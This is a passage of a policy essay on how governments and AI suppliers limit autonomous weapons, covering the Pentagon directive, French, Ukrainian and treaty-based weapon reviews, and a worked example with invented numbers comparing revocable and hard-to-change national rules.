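Both sides have decent arguments. A model's maker often knows more about how it fails than a general does, and may be the only party willing to delay a sale. But voters cannot remove a company's managers, and an army can hardly plan a battle around software that a supplier might withdraw. The government's position would be easier to accept if the public could see how the Pentagon applies its own tests.

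The Pentagon told Bloomberg in June that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". If that is accurate, a supplier's refusal to allow fully autonomous use would not affect current operations, and the dispute was about preserving the option for future use. Claude reportedly helped with targeting in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, but as decision support, which falls outside the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon.

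A supplier's limit is a weak substitute for a rule because it covers only that company's products, and the president's order tells agencies to bring in models from several companies. It also doesn't cover the small image-recognition programs that guide drones in Ukraine, which an army can get without a large AI company.

### Declarations and review duties elsewhere

Some other governments have taken positions that sound stricter than the American one. In 2013 France said it did not intend to acquire robotic weapons that could fire on their own, which would rule out weapons that the American directive only requires to be reviewed. But the statement included no procedure, so it gave French officials no test for doubtful cases, such as a missile that chooses between several ships.

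Ukraine officially denies that it fields autonomous weapons, but it has reportedly tested self-targeting systems in Crimea. The denial and the reports are compatible if testing does not count as fielding. The American directive draws a similar line, defining fielding as making a weapon available for operational use "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments". During a war, an army can test a weapon extensively on the enemy before acknowledging that it has fielded it.

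As parties to Additional Protocol I, Australia and Germany must review new weapons unless they leave the treaty, though they can rewrite their guidance for reviewers as easily as the Pentagon can rewrite its directive. The United States is not a party and reviews weapons under its own policy. A treaty can therefore make a national procedure harder to abandon even if each state still judges its own weapons.

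### What an early but revocable rule achieves

The American directive is better timed than the elements agreed in Geneva. It came before most of the weapons it regulates, and it applies to development and fielding, whereas the elements leave out earlier references to design and development. The directive also supplied working definitions, and it distinguished a particular enemy formation from tanks in general three years before the chair in Geneva did. Whether or not the chair took this distinction from the directive, a national rule can show other governments that such a distinction is usable.

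The directive has also survived several changes of president since 2012, which is some evidence that easily changed rules can endure. The evidence is limited because a rule is harder to keep when a useful weapon is waiting for approval, and for much of that time the United States may have had few weapons that the senior review would have held back.

The earlier example, which uses invented numbers, can show how much this matters. In it, an early rule on a harmful weapon prevents 90 units of harm, and a mistaken rule on a useful weapon loses 2 units a year. This version counts only the effects of one country's own weapons. A rule that is hard to change takes five years to correct and always stays in force when the weapon is harmful. A revocable rule takes one year to correct, but the government may drop it even when the weapon is harmful, and then it prevents nothing.

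| Type of national rule | Cost if the weapon is useful | Harm prevented if it is harmful | Break-even probability of harm | Net gain if harm is 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to change | 10 | 90 | 10% | 40 |
| Revocable, always kept when needed | 2 | 90 | 2% | 44 |
| Revocable, dropped half the times it is needed | 2 | 45 | 4% | 21.5 |
| Revocable, dropped nine times in ten | 2 | 9 | 18% | 3.5 |

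A revocable rule is worth having if the chance of harm is above about 4 per cent, even if the government keeps it only half the times it is needed. But if the chance of harm is 50 per cent, the government must keep the rule at least 91 per cent of the times it is needed for it to do better than a rule that is hard to change. That is a demanding standard for a department that also wants the weapon, especially when most of the people at risk live in other countries. If Congress passed the Senate committee's text, the rule would be harder to drop than it is now, but still easier to amend than a treaty.

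A national rule cannot restrain other countries. The Pentagon's new targeting doctrine cites adversaries' progress as a reason American forces may need completely autonomous systems. The United States is therefore most likely to relax its rule when another country fields such a weapon first, and neither the directive nor the Senate bill could stop that country from doing so.
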